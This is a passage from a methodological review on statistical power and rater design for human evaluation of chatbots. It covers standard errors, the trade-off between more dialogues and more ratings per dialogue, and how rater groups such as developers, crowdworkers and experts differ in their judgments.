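- t is the spread of raters' personal preferences between the systems. One rater might like B better by 0.6 points and another might slightly prefer A.
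- d is the spread in quality between dialogues with the same system.
- e is the residual, such as the effect of a rater's mood or a slip of attention.

The last two terms have a factor of 2 because each system has its own dialogues and its own noise. The first term has no such factor, because t already describes a difference between the systems. The formula assumes every rater scores as many dialogues from A as from B, so each rater's strictness cancels out.

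Strictness can still lead a rater to prefer one system over another if the rater is stricter about some qualities than others. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) found this uneven strictness among trainers who scored recordings of an AI agent. One trainer's scores were 1.40 standard deviations below a colleague's for latency (how long the agent took to respond), but only 0.13 below for conversation structure. If B gave better answers than A but took longer, the first trainer might prefer A and the second B. In that study, differences between fortnightly batches explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the trainer's identity raised this to 16.2%.

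### The standard error of B's lead

Suppose that t is 0.3, d is 0.5 and e is 0.9 on the 1-to-5 scale. These values are illustrative, but they are not extreme. If B's true lead is 0.3, they mean that about one person in six would personally prefer A. With three raters, 100 dialogues per system and three ratings per dialogue:

- raters' preferences: 0.09/3 = 0.0300
- dialogues: 0.50/100 = 0.0050
- residual: 1.62/300 = 0.0054

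The total variance is 0.0404, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.20. This is the typical distance between the observed lead and the true lead in a study like this one. About three quarters of the variance comes from having only three raters. B's observed lead of 0.3 is 1.5 standard errors from zero, short of the 1.96 needed for significance.

If the group ignored who gave which rating and treated all 300 ratings of each system as independent, it would calculate a standard error of about 0.08. B's lead would then look overwhelming, at more than three and a half standard errors from zero. If people in general liked A and B equally, about 41% of studies that made this mistake would still report a significant difference, instead of the intended 5%.

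Having the three raters read 1,000 dialogues per system would give them ten times as much work but only reduce the standard error from 0.20 to 0.18. If the group instead spread the original 600 ratings over 30 raters, with each reading 10 dialogues from each system, the standard error would fall to 0.12.

### Why the usual formula flatters a three-rater study

The minimum detectable difference is usually 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for significance and 0.84 for 80% power. Both values come from the normal distribution, so using them treats the standard error as known. But the group has only three raters from which to estimate how much raters vary, and those three may be unusually alike by chance.

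The t distribution allows for this uncertainty. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of computer code, not dialogue, uses it to calculate minimum detectable effects. For three independent observations, the two multipliers grow to 4.30 and 1.06, so the minimum detectable difference is 5.36 standard errors instead of 2.8. For 30 observations, the multipliers are 2.05 and 0.85, almost the same as those from the normal distribution.

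| Raters | Dialogues per system | Total ratings | Standard error | Minimum detectable difference (normal) | Minimum detectable difference (t distribution) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 600 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 100 | 600 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 100 | 600 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

By the better calculation, the group's study could reliably detect only a lead of more than one point on a five-point scale. Its power to detect a true lead of 0.3 is about 16%, half of what the normal distribution gives (32%). The 95% confidence interval around B's observed lead is roughly −0.6 to 1.2.

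The same 600 ratings would give about 80% power if they came from 100 raters who each read three dialogues per system. Spreading them over even more raters would add little power, because nearly all of the remaining error would come from the dialogues and the residual.

### Exaggerated leads and wrong signs

Gelman and Carlin calculate the risk of both errors from the standard error and an assumed true difference. The table shows the results of their method for A and B, using a standard error of 0.20 and the normal distribution.

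| True lead of B | Power | Average exaggeration in significant results | Significant results that favour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 80% | 1.12 times | almost none |
| 0.30 | 32% | 1.75 times | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 8% | 4.8 times | 9% |

No lead below 0.39 can be significant in this design. If the true lead is 0.3, every significant result in B's favour therefore overstates it, and the leads in those results average a little over 0.5. A later team that expected a difference of 0.5 would plan a study much too small, and would probably fail to confirm the finding.

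A large sample doesn't remove the problem if the true difference is tiny. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people that appeared to show that very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl first. The standard error was 3.3 points, and earlier research on births suggested that any real difference was well under one point. Even if the true difference were a full point, a statistically significant result would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and overstate the difference eightfold on average.

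*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these calculations help little in designing studies or interpreting results. It recommends testing against the smallest difference that would matter, instead of against zero, and considering the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed difference that could be significant. For A and B, that is the 0.39 above. It is easy to publish alongside a result because finding it requires no guess about the true difference. But a reader who wants to know whether a significant lead of 0.5 is exaggerated still needs some idea of what true leads are plausible, which makes Gelman and Carlin's calculation hard to avoid.

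### Estimating power by simulation

The variance formula suits a balanced design. Simulation is more flexible when some raters drop out or read different numbers of dialogues. The researcher assumes a true lead for B and values for t, d and e. A computer then repeatedly draws imaginary raters and dialogues, generates their scores and runs the planned significance test. The power is the share of runs in which B is significantly ahead.

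Card and colleagues used this method to examine human ratings in language research. To get realistic values, they fitted mixed-effects models to six existing sets of ratings. A mixed-effects model estimates the average difference between systems while accounting for how strict each rater is, how good each item is, and how much the difference varies between raters and between items. Only one of the six sets was dialogue, consisting of replies in Reddit conversations, and the rest were translations, summaries and other generated text.

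They then simulated 200 experiments for each combination of raters, items and true difference. The most common design at EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language technology, used three raters and 100 items. With the high-variance values, which were typical of most of their data, this design was underpowered unless the difference was about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. That equals 0.8 points on a 1-to-5 scale, which is more than twice B's lead. With the low-variance values, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items required at least ten ratings per item.

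When adjusted for the fact that both systems respond to the same items, the variance formula gives a minimum detectable difference of 0.19, nearly the same as the high-variance simulation. By this formula, the three raters' personal preferences account for about 86% of the variance.

In the simulation, every rater scored every item, so "3 workers" means that the whole study had only three raters. That matches A and B, but many crowdsourced studies collect three ratings per dialogue from a much larger pool. If the same number of ratings had been split among 24 people, the minimum detectable difference would have been about 0.1, half as large as with three. The finding therefore doesn't apply to every study that reports three ratings per item.

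Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, corrected this and two other features of the simulation. They gave each rater only 25 items, so collecting three ratings for each of 100 items per system requires 24 raters. They also replaced the 1.96 threshold, which is too lenient for small studies, with a test that adjusts for the amount of data.

For the third change, Howcroft and Rieser used an ordinal model. The earlier simulation treated the step from 1 to 2 on the rating scale as equal to the step from 4 to 5, whereas an ordinal model assumes only that higher scores mean higher quality and estimates the size of each step from the data. In their simulations, this model detected differences more often than the standard one in every setting, and did about as well with 50 items as the standard one did with 100. The real gain may be smaller,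 because they generated the simulated scores from an ordinal model, which gave that method an advantage. Even so, researchers can change the analysis without paying for more raters.

In the evaluation data, which included one set of chit-chat replies, 9 of 12 differences between systems were smaller than three quarters of a step on the rating scale. With 100 items and three ratings of each, detecting even a difference of three quarters of a step with 80% power required the ordinal model, unless the variance was low.

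### Newer evidence on chatbots and other systems

The best recent evidence about conversations comes from Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They used the chatbot-safety ratings in DICES-350, where 123 raters all judged the same 350 conversations. They repeatedly used these ratings to simulate two models, one whose answers matched the raters' and one with 30% of its answers changed at random, and tested whether they could tell the two apart.

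One version of the test tracked each rater across all the conversations. The other drew raters afresh for each conversation, as if nobody had judged more than one. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.045 with tracking and 0.019 without it, so ignoring who gave each rating made the evidence look stronger than it was.

The effect was larger in a collection of social media comments, where the same raters judged every comment in a batch of 20. Taking the batches into account raised the number of ratings needed for significance from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures. These experiments compared models that imitate raters' labels rather than two chatbots of different quality, so the exact numbers of ratings may not apply to a study like that of A and B.

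The sample size calculation is different for first-party studies, because each person usually talks to one chatbot and rates it once. *Mind the Style* (2026), which examined how a chatbot's communication style affects its users, calculated its sample size in advance. Earlier studies typically found differences of 0.25 to 0.40 standard deviations on outcomes such as trust and satisfaction. Detecting a difference of 0.30 with 80% power takes 170 to 180 people per group, and detecting 0.50 takes 64. The study recruited 470 people for three groups, or about 157 each, which gives roughly 76% power for a difference of 0.30.

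B's lead of 0.3 is also about 0.3 standard deviations under the illustrative values. Detecting it with first-party raters would therefore take at least 350 people, half using A and half using B. A third-party study can use fewer raters because each reads dialogues from both systems, which cancels out differences in strictness. A first-party study of about 50 people per chatbot would have low power. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) calculates that a study with 48 people per group has 40% power to detect a difference of 0.35 standard deviations, and that significant results would exaggerate the difference by a factor of 1.58.

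Ranking several systems can take even more raters. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) estimated how many raters were needed for a stable ranking of synthetic voices in Indian languages, meaning one whose correlation with the full study's ranking reached 0.95. This took about 200 raters for five systems but only about 100 for seven. The difference may arise because the threshold is stricter for shorter lists. If two neighbouring systems swap places, the correlation falls to 0.90 in a list of five but only to 0.96 in a list of seven. With 200 raters, adding more sentences made the scores more precise but did little to stabilise the ranking.

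Model judges have a similar weakness. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 scores that nine model judges gave to dozens of systems. Each judge was biased towards particular systems, and with a single judge, adding questions could not remove the resulting error, which corresponds to t²/R in the formula for human raters. The smallest difference a benchmark could detect was between 0.41 and 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while the median of 60 published improvements was 0.28.

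Anand sets that limit at 1.96 standard errors, where power is only about 50%. At 80% power the range would be 0.59 to 1.77. However, the panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, which added to the disagreement. With pairwise comparisons, the variance from the judges' leanings fell to about a hundredth of the variance between systems. The judges were models, so it is unknown whether pairwise comparison would reduce human raters' differences in preference as much.

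A power calculation also applies only to the question it was made for. Müller and colleagues chose their sample size to detect agreement among raters, so their calculation does not show whether the same design could detect a 0.3-point difference between two recommenders.

### When three raters are enough

Researchers sometimes defend a small study by saying the difference is too large to miss, and they are right if the true difference is that large. If 80% of people prefer system B to system A, 20 raters are enough to detect the preference. Three raters could reliably detect a lead of about 1.1 points for B, which is conceivable if A is an old system that often fails to answer the question.

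It is hard to know beforehand that the difference is so large. The study's own result can't establish it, because in a small study a difference is significant only when the observed lead is large, whatever the true difference. For the same reason, Card and colleagues advise against calculating power from the observed difference, which only restates the p-value. The assumption has to come from other evidence, which mostly points to small differences. The HGCRS film recommender's leads, for example, were a little smaller than B's. Anand found that systems became harder to tell apart when the comparison included only current leading models.

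The harder it is for a study to reach significance, the more a significant result depends on luck. Gelman and Carlin call it a misconception that a significant result is especially impressive when it comes from a small study, where a difference is harder to detect.

Even unanimous agreement can be due to chance when there are few raters. If people in general were evenly divided between A and B, three raters would all prefer the same one a quarter of the time. That probability falls below 5% only with six or more raters.

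Three raters can be enough when people would hardly differ in their answers. Careful raters should nearly always agree on whether the assistant recommended a film that exists, because that is a matter of fact. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, the trainers largely agreed about events, such as whether the video froze, but disagreed about matters of degree, such as whether a pause was too long. If t were 0.05 instead of 0.3 in the example of A and B, three raters would give a standard error of 0.11, the same as 100 raters with the original value. Three raters are too few to estimate t, so the evidence for such a low value would have to come from earlier studies with more raters.

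A small panel is also enough for finding faults or testing the instructions and questions before the main study, because none of these tasks involves a claim about which system people prefer.

The group could also claim only that these three people rated B higher. Then t no longer matters, because the claim does not extend to other raters. The standard error falls to 0.10, so B's lead of 0.3 is almost three standard errors from zero.

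## More dialogues or more ratings for each dialogue

The group behind A and B used its 600 ratings on 200 dialogues, three for each. The same money would have paid for one rating of each of 600 dialogues, or 30 ratings of each of 20. More dialogues give a wider sample of what the systems do (breadth), and more ratings per dialogue give a more reliable score for each one (depth). Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare this choice to judging a restaurant, where a thousand people can each try one meal or 20 people can all try the same 50 meals.

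Published advice ranges from one rating per item to a hundred. Most, but not all, of this disagreement arises because the studies were measuring different things.

### The case for one rating each

The older argument concerns training data. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, simulated crowd workers who sort examples into two classes so that a program can learn from their labels. With a fixed budget, each repeat label means one fewer new example. When workers were right only 55% of the time, repeat labels produced a more accurate program on just 5 of 12 real datasets. They helped most when the budget was small, the workers were moderately accurate and the learning method was flexible enough to memorise mistakes. In one simulation with workers who were right 75% of the time, single labels produced a more accurate program only once the budget reached about 60,000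 labels. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, likewise found that single labels are better for training once workers' quality passes a threshold.

Neither result settles how to evaluate a chatbot. A program that learns from many examples can average out scattered errors, and Lin and colleagues explicitly exempt test data, which they think clearly needs repeat labels.

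Dorner and Hardt dispute that exemption in *Don't Label Twice* (2024). They study how to pick the more accurate of two classifiers (programs that answer yes or no about each item) when the human labels contain errors. They prove that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label on each of many items gives the best chance of picking the right classifier.

The case of three labels shows roughly why. Errors in the labels shrink the apparent gap between the classifiers. Taking the majority of three labels per item widens that gap by a factor of at most 1.5. Using those labels on three times as many items leaves the gap unchanged but cuts the noise by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which is a larger improvement. Dorner and Hardt list three exceptions: when the researcher wants to know a classifier's exact accuracy and not only which classifier is better, when new items are expensive, and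 when the label errors happen to favour the worse classifier.

The best evidence on generated text comes from translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues found that studies that rated a set of documents once were consistently more stable than studies that rated half as many documents twice. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, counting one human translation in each group. Three translators rated each document, so the researchers could simulate many smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings. They measured stability by how often a second study kept the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly in the first.

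Their agreement figures help to explain this, because raters who disagree about one text can still agree about which system is better over many texts. Two English–Chinese raters' rankings of the systems had an average correlation (Kendall's tau, which compares orderings) of only 0.29 on a single document, but 0.85 over all the documents both had rated.

Riley and colleagues also found that having the same translator rate every system's version of a document roughly doubled stability for English–German, compared with assigning translations freely. Two chatbot conversations are seldom as closely matched as two translations of the same document, but a research group can at least give each rater equal numbers of conversations from A and B. In the translation study, this weaker form of balance produced a large part of the gain. Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may suit untrained raters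 less well, and they never tested more than two ratings per item.

### The case for many ratings each

The main argument for depth comes from Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* The models in their study don't hold conversations. They score items, for instance by how toxic a comment is, and the question is which model comes closer to a panel of people. This makes them more like model judges than like chatbots. The method has five steps:

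1. Fit a response model to real ratings. The researchers take the average and the spread of the ratings for each item in an existing dataset, and look for statistical distributions that reproduce how these vary from item to item.
2. Simulate a human reference panel and two models. For each of N imaginary items, the computer draws an average and a spread, and from these it draws K ratings for the panel and K for each model. One model follows the panel's distribution exactly. The computer slightly distorts the other's.
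3. Score both models against the panel. One measure is mean absolute error, the distance between the model's average and the panel's average on each item, averaged over the items. Another, "wins", is the share of items on which the better model comes closer.
4. Compute a p-value, the probability that a significance test reports. To do so, the researchers repeat the simulation thousands of times, and compare the results with data in which they have mixed the two models' answers together.
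5. Vary N and K while holding N × K, the size of the budget, constant. One model is better by construction, so a lower p-value means a more sensitive design.

For mean absolute error, the p-value fell as the number of ratings per item (K) rose, and at the same budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could be better than fewer. Even with 1,000 items, reaching significance required at least 25 ratings per item. Homan and colleagues conclude that 5 to 10 ratings per item are too few for many common measures. The "wins" measure gained more from extra items than from extra ratings, because a small change in an item's score usually leaves the winner the same.

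These results rest largely on ratings of offensiveness and toxicity. The two main datasets contain 107,620 social media comments and 3,057 tweets, with five ratings per item. Five ratings are too few to show how a hundred people would rate the same comment, so Homan and colleagues had to assume the shape of the distribution of ratings.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the method to categorical answers, using data that included the DICES chatbot-safety ratings. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with up to 500 ratings per item. The table gives the smallest budget that reached significance on DICES for one level of distortion. Total variation and KL divergence compare the full distribution of the model's answers with the panel's, while accuracy compares only the most common answer.

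| Measure | Ratings needed | Ratings per conversation with the lowest p-value | Conversations this leaves | Ratings per conversation with the narrowest confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Wins | 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 1 |
| Total variation | 500 | 80 | about 6 | 7 |
| KL divergence | 1,000 | 300 | about 3 | 100 |

Six conversations may be enough in a simulation, where the computer draws them at random from a known distribution, but they would be a poor sample of what a real chatbot does. The best design also depends on the goal. For total variation, 80 ratings per conversation gave the lowest p-value, but 7 gave the narrowest confidence interval. In their summary for practitioners, Korn and Welty recommend more than 10 raters per item for capturing the range of opinion, and more items for matching the majority answer. The team has not checked its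 results with new ratings because it could not afford to collect them.

### Why depth helps with mean absolute error

Mean absolute error favours collecting more ratings per item over adding items, because it ignores the direction of each error, so noise doesn't cancel out across items. Suppose a flawed model scores every item 0.3 points too high, and single ratings vary around an item's true average with a standard deviation of 0.9. With one rating each from the model and the panel, even a perfect model's ratings differ from the panel's by 1.016 points on average. The flawed model's differ by 1.044 points, so its 0.3-point flaw adds only 0.028 to the measured error.

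With 100 ratings per item, the average errors are about 0.10 and 0.30, so the gap is 0.20. If the panel supplies 1,000 ratings in all, the gap is a little under one standard error when the ratings cover 1,000 items, and more than four standard errors when they cover 10. However, that calculation assumes the model has the same flaw on every item. If it failed badly on some items and not at all on others, a sample of 10 could easily miss the failures.

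Comparing A's and B's average scores keeps the direction of each error, so an undeserved 5 for one dialogue can offset an undeserved 2 for another, even if nobody rates either dialogue again. The result for mean absolute error therefore doesn't apply to a comparison of average ratings. Homan and colleagues note that their method could handle systems that receive ratings directly, by dropping the reference panel and modelling only those ratings.

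### More ratings or more people

Pandita and colleagues' 2026 study, which followed raters across items, seems at first to strengthen the case for more ratings per conversation (K). With a budget of 1,000 ratings of the DICES conversations, the best K for mean absolute error was 40 (25 conversations) when the simulation drew new raters for each conversation, and 100 (10 conversations) when it followed the same raters throughout. The best K may be higher still, since 100 was the largest they tried.

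But when the simulation followed raters, every rater judged every conversation, so K was both the number of ratings per conversation and the number of people in the study. The rise from 40 to 100 may therefore reflect the value of having more people, which a research group can also get by giving different dialogues to different raters.

The variance formula for B's lead separates the two because it has its own term for the number of raters. The table shows its results for 600 ratings, with the same illustrative spreads as before. In the third column, each of 30 raters scores 10 dialogues from each system. In the fourth, every rater judges every dialogue, as in the DICES simulation, so the number of raters equals the number of ratings per dialogue.

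| Ratings per dialogue | Dialogues per system | Standard error of B's lead with 30 raters | Standard error of B's lead if the same raters judge everything | Reliability of one dialogue's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.93 |

In simulation, the best number of ratings per dialogue depends on how raters are assigned. If the same raters judge every dialogue, the standard error is lowest, at 0.17, with about seven ratings per dialogue, and one rating is far too few. If every design has 30 raters, one rating per dialogue is best, and the standard error rises steadily with each extra rating.

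In the translation study, too, rating more items once worked better than rating fewer items twice. Both designs drew on the same small pool of translators, so the number of people hardly changed.

One conflict, over accuracy on DICES, is harder to explain. *Forest vs Tree* found that 1,000 ratings were enough and that one per conversation was best. At the same nominal level of distortion, the 2026 study needed 5,000 ratings and found 40 per conversation best, even when it drew new raters for each conversation. *Forest vs Tree* generated its data from a fitted distribution, while the 2026 study resampled the real ratings, which may explain the difference. The best number of ratings per conversation moved from 1 to 40 on the same conversations and the same measure, so copying any of these numbers into a study of film recommenders would be unwise.

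### Comparing A and B with 600 ratings

To support the claim that B is better on average, the group should collect one rating for each of 300 dialogues per system and spread the ratings over many people. With 30 raters, the minimum detectable difference is 0.29 for one rating per dialogue, 0.34 for three and about 0.7 for 30. If 300 raters each score one dialogue from each system, the standard error falls slightly further, from 0.10 to 0.09. With only the original three raters, switching to one rating per dialogue would barely help.

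A budget that counts only ratings treats dialogues as free. That is nearly true if a language model plays the user, but not if the group pays people to talk to the recommenders. With a fixed number of raters, the number of ratings per dialogue that gives the most precision for the money is:

(e ÷ d) × √(cost of one dialogue ÷ cost of one rating)

Here e is the residual spread and d is the spread in quality between dialogues, so e ÷ d is 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8. Three ratings per dialogue is best when a dialogue costs about 2.8 times as much as a rating. Joko and Hasibi's raters needed about two minutes per dialogue. If users and raters earn the same hourly pay, the customary three ratings would be about right when a conversation takes a paid user five to six minutes. This case falls under Dorner and Hardt's exception for expensive items, which probably covers many studies with real users.

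### Scoring single dialogues and checking a model judge

A designer who wants to find B's worst conversations needs a reliable score for each dialogue, which a single rating doesn't provide. The last column of the table is based on an assumed reliability of 0.30 for one rating, the value Müller and colleagues found for satisfaction. (The spreads assumed for A and B would make it slightly lower, 0.24 at best.) Ten ratings per dialogue raise the reliability to 0.81, but the budget then covers only 30 dialogues from each system. Müller and colleagues advise against relying on one rater's scores. This is good advice for judging particular dialogues, but single ratings can still be used to compare averages over hundreds of them.

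Estimating the spread of opinion about a particular dialogue requires even more ratings. If 60% of people would like a dialogue, a sample of 10 raters gives an estimate of that share with a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, and a sample of 100 reduces the margin to about 10. Two ratings per dialogue are enough to estimate how much raters disagree on average, provided there are many dialogues.

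When a group checks a model judge against human ratings, collecting several ratings per dialogue helps mainly by letting the group estimate the noise in those ratings. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.80 with the averages that an unlimited supply of raters would give. Their correlation would be about 0.44 with single ratings of 600 dialogues and about 0.60 with three-rating averages for 200 dialogues. Noise in the human scores limits the correlation that even a perfect judge could reach to 0.55 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. Dividing by these ceilings recovers 0.80 both times, with a standard error of about 0.06, so the extra ratings per dialogue add no precision if the group already knows the ceiling. But it usually doesn't, and it can't calculate the ceiling from one rating per dialogue. A reader who saw only the 0.44 might reject a good judge.

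Müller and colleagues warn of the opposite danger, that a judge which closely matches single ratings has probably learned their noise. This is a risk if the judge was tuned on those same ratings, but a judge never exposed to them could match their noise only by luck.

A group that only wants to know which of two judges is better does not need the ceiling, and Dorner and Hardt's argument for single labels applies again, at least for yes-or-no answers. Resnick and colleagues show that when judges are supposed to match what individual people think, scoring them against a panel's majority vote can rank them in the wrong order. For example, three dialogues might be liked by 55%, 55% and 95% of people. One judge labels the first two as liked and the third as disliked, and the other does the reverse. Against a large panel's majority vote, the first judge gets two dialogues right and the other gets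 one. But the first judge agrees with a randomly chosen person 38% of the time, and the other 62%.

The group behind A and B could get most of both benefits with a mixed design. For each system, it could collect one rating for each of 200 dialogues and five for each of another 20, for a total of 600 ratings across both systems. With 30 raters, the standard error of B's lead would be 0.11, barely worse than with single ratings throughout. The 40 dialogues with five ratings would give a rough estimate of reliability, with a margin of error of about 0.15 around a value of 0.30. Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting such a sample first, so that researchers can correct unclear instructions before paying for the rest.

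## Who the raters are and whom they can speak for

Spreading the 600 ratings of A and B over more people makes the estimate of B's lead more precise, but only for people like those the group recruited. If all 30 raters study computer science at one university, the result describes how such students judge the two recommenders. It may not hold for people who just want a film for the evening.

"Background" covers at least six characteristics, each of which could change a rating by a different route.

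| Characteristic | How it could change a rating |
|---|---|
| Recruitment source | Students, paid workers and volunteers have different reasons for taking part |
| Expertise | Trained raters notice faults that others miss, or apply a written policy instead of their own taste |
| Experience with chatbots | People judge a reply against the best replies they have seen elsewhere |
| Viewpoint | First-party raters know what they wanted, and may feel attached to a conversation they held |
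| Language | Someone reading a second language may miss an awkward phrase or misread an idiom |
| Demographics | People of different ages, ethnic groups or countries have had different experiences, which shape what they find useful or offensive |

A description such as "graduate students from our department" specifies several rater characteristics at once. If such a group disagrees with crowdworkers, it is hard to tell which characteristic is responsible.

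### Four groups judge the same four chatbots

The most direct comparison comes from Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*. They took 400 conversations with four chatbots built for open-ended chat, and collected judgments from four groups of native English speakers who saw the same instructions:

- 46 interactive students, who rated conversations they had held themselves
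- 8 external students from the same university, who read transcripts
- 32 professional crowdworkers with a record of good work for SurgeHQ, an annotation company
- 3 chatbot developers, none of whom had worked on the four chatbots

The groups rated dialogues on Likert scales for eight qualities, including relevance, consistency and overall quality, and made pairwise choices between dialogues on the same qualities. The two small groups did not finish all the evaluations, even over several months. The developers scored 177 of the 400 dialogues and made 72 pairwise choices.

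Raters from different groups seldom agreed closely about a dialogue. Alpha between groups exceeded 0.5 in only 6 of 96 comparisons, all involving the developers. The table shows alpha for Likert ratings of overall quality. Within-group figures come from dialogues that two members of the group rated. No two interactive students rated the same dialogue, so that group has no within-group figure.

| | Developers | External students | Crowdworkers | Interactive students |
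|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| External students | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Interactive students | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.23 | n/a |

These low figures alone do not show that the groups judge chatbots differently. Crowdworkers agreed with each other at 0.29 and with the other groups at 0.23 to 0.33, so replacing one crowdworker with a student or a developer made little difference to agreement. The figures within groups are also rough. The developers' 0.61 comes from 25 dialogues, and their perfect alpha of 1.00 for pairwise choices about quality comes from 11 pairs.

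In a study like that of A and B, it matters more that the groups agree about the chatbots than about single dialogues. To measure agreement about the chatbots, Finch and colleagues calculated an effect size for each pair of chatbots, which is the gap between them in standard deviations (or a similar measure for win rates). They then averaged the absolute differences between two groups' effect sizes. For Likert ratings, the students and crowdworkers rarely differed by more than 0.2. The developers often differed from the others by more than 0.4, especially in pairwise choices.

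If two groups held identical opinions and each rated 100 dialogues per chatbot, noise in the individual ratings would still make their effect sizes differ by roughly 0.15 on average. The lay groups' Likert results are therefore close to what one would expect if recruitment source made no difference. For the developers, who rated fewer dialogues, the expected difference from noise is about 0.2 for Likert ratings and 0.25 for pairwise choices. Their actual gap of more than 0.4 is too large for this noise to explain. But the calculation leaves out the personal tastes of the three developers, and three people are too few to show whether developers in general judge this way.

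The developers also saw larger gaps between the chatbots than any other group did, so they may have preferred the same chatbots as the other groups, only more strongly. Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to predict what laypeople will think, which seems prudent even though the evidence is thin. A research group that asks its own members to rate two chatbots risks reporting a larger gap than the public would see.

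Their other recommendation, to prefer Likert ratings because they are more consistent across groups, is less well supported, because the 200 or so pairwise choices per group gave a slightly noisier comparison than the 400 scores, and the two kinds of effect size are not on exactly the same scale. Still, the result does not support the hope that pairwise comparison will reduce differences between human raters as much as Anand found it did for model judges.

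Comparing the two groups of students is the cleanest test of viewpoint, because both came from the same university through the same kind of email advertisement. They agreed weakly about overall quality (0.28) and not at all about informativeness (0.00). On consistency, meaning whether a chatbot contradicts itself, the external students and the crowdworkers came closest to each other in how they compared the chatbots. Finch and colleagues suggest that readers are less emotionally involved than participants and so judge matters of fact more objectively. That is plausible, though two groups of readers could also agree because they overlook the same things. The two groups of students were also not quite alike apart from viewpoint. Many students volunteered to talk to chatbots but few to read transcripts, so the few who read them may have been unusual.

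All four chatbots date from 2020 or 2021, when contradictions and irrelevant replies were common, and almost anyone can spot such faults. Current systems make fewer of them, so ratings can depend more on taste, and raters' backgrounds could matter more than they did in this study. No published study reviewed here has repeated the comparison with current chatbots and larger groups.

### Experts and crowdworkers

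Mehri and colleagues report that trained experts usually agree with each other more than crowdworkers do, and are better at detecting differences between systems. Experts are therefore attractive when a study can collect only a few ratings, although they are hard to recruit and their verdicts may differ from other people's.

Different groups of raters often agree when researchers average over many conversations and quite different systems. Finch and colleagues cite an early result from the Alexa Prize, a chatbot competition run by Amazon, in which users' and employees' ratings of 15 chatbots had a correlation of 0.93. But these student-built chatbots probably ranged from poor to good, and almost any raters can rank systems of very unequal quality.

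The gap is much larger for safety judgments. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) compared the majority opinion of a large crowd with the labels of trust and safety experts on 350 chatbot conversations. The crowd and the experts disagreed on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. Careless rating would have produced errors in both directions, so the experts evidently applied a stricter standard.

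Those experts write the company's rating guidelines, and one of them labelled each conversation before a pool of five checked it. The crowd answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar topics from their own point of view. Some of the gap between the experts and the crowd also comes from taking a majority vote, because a conversation that 45% of the crowd found unsafe counts as safe. Experts are the right raters for checking whether a chatbot follows a safety policy, but a claim that the public finds it safe needs the crowd's ratings, and a minority as large as 45% would be worth reporting too.

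### Raters who have seen better chatbots

People's standards change with experience. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters there see two anonymous models' answers to their own prompt and choose the better one, a tie, or "both are bad". The researchers kept only votes on pairs of models that had not changed during the period, so any shift in the verdicts had to come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

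The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base of about 17%. In 14 pairs that voters had judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The share also rose within individual voters over time (1.90 points a month), and people who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. The rise remained after controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. The evidence on individuals is a little weaker than it sounds because the log identifies voters only by network address, which a household or an office may share.

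Yet voters' preferences between models did not shift. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. This fits with the four-group study, where Likert comparisons between chatbots were also stable, since raters' harshness cancels out when one chatbot's average is subtracted from another's.

The group therefore cannot compare film recommender A's average from a 2023 paper, say 3.6, with B's average from new raters. The new raters have probably used better assistants and would give A less than 3.6 today. The group has to collect ratings of both systems from the same kind of people at the same time.

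People's ideas about what they want seem to change more slowly. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people who had rated chatbots two years before. The share who used chatbots daily had risen from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19% to 2%. When shown the description of good AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Seeing their own words may have encouraged them to agree, but over half also declined the chance to edit the text.

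### Age, ethnicity and country

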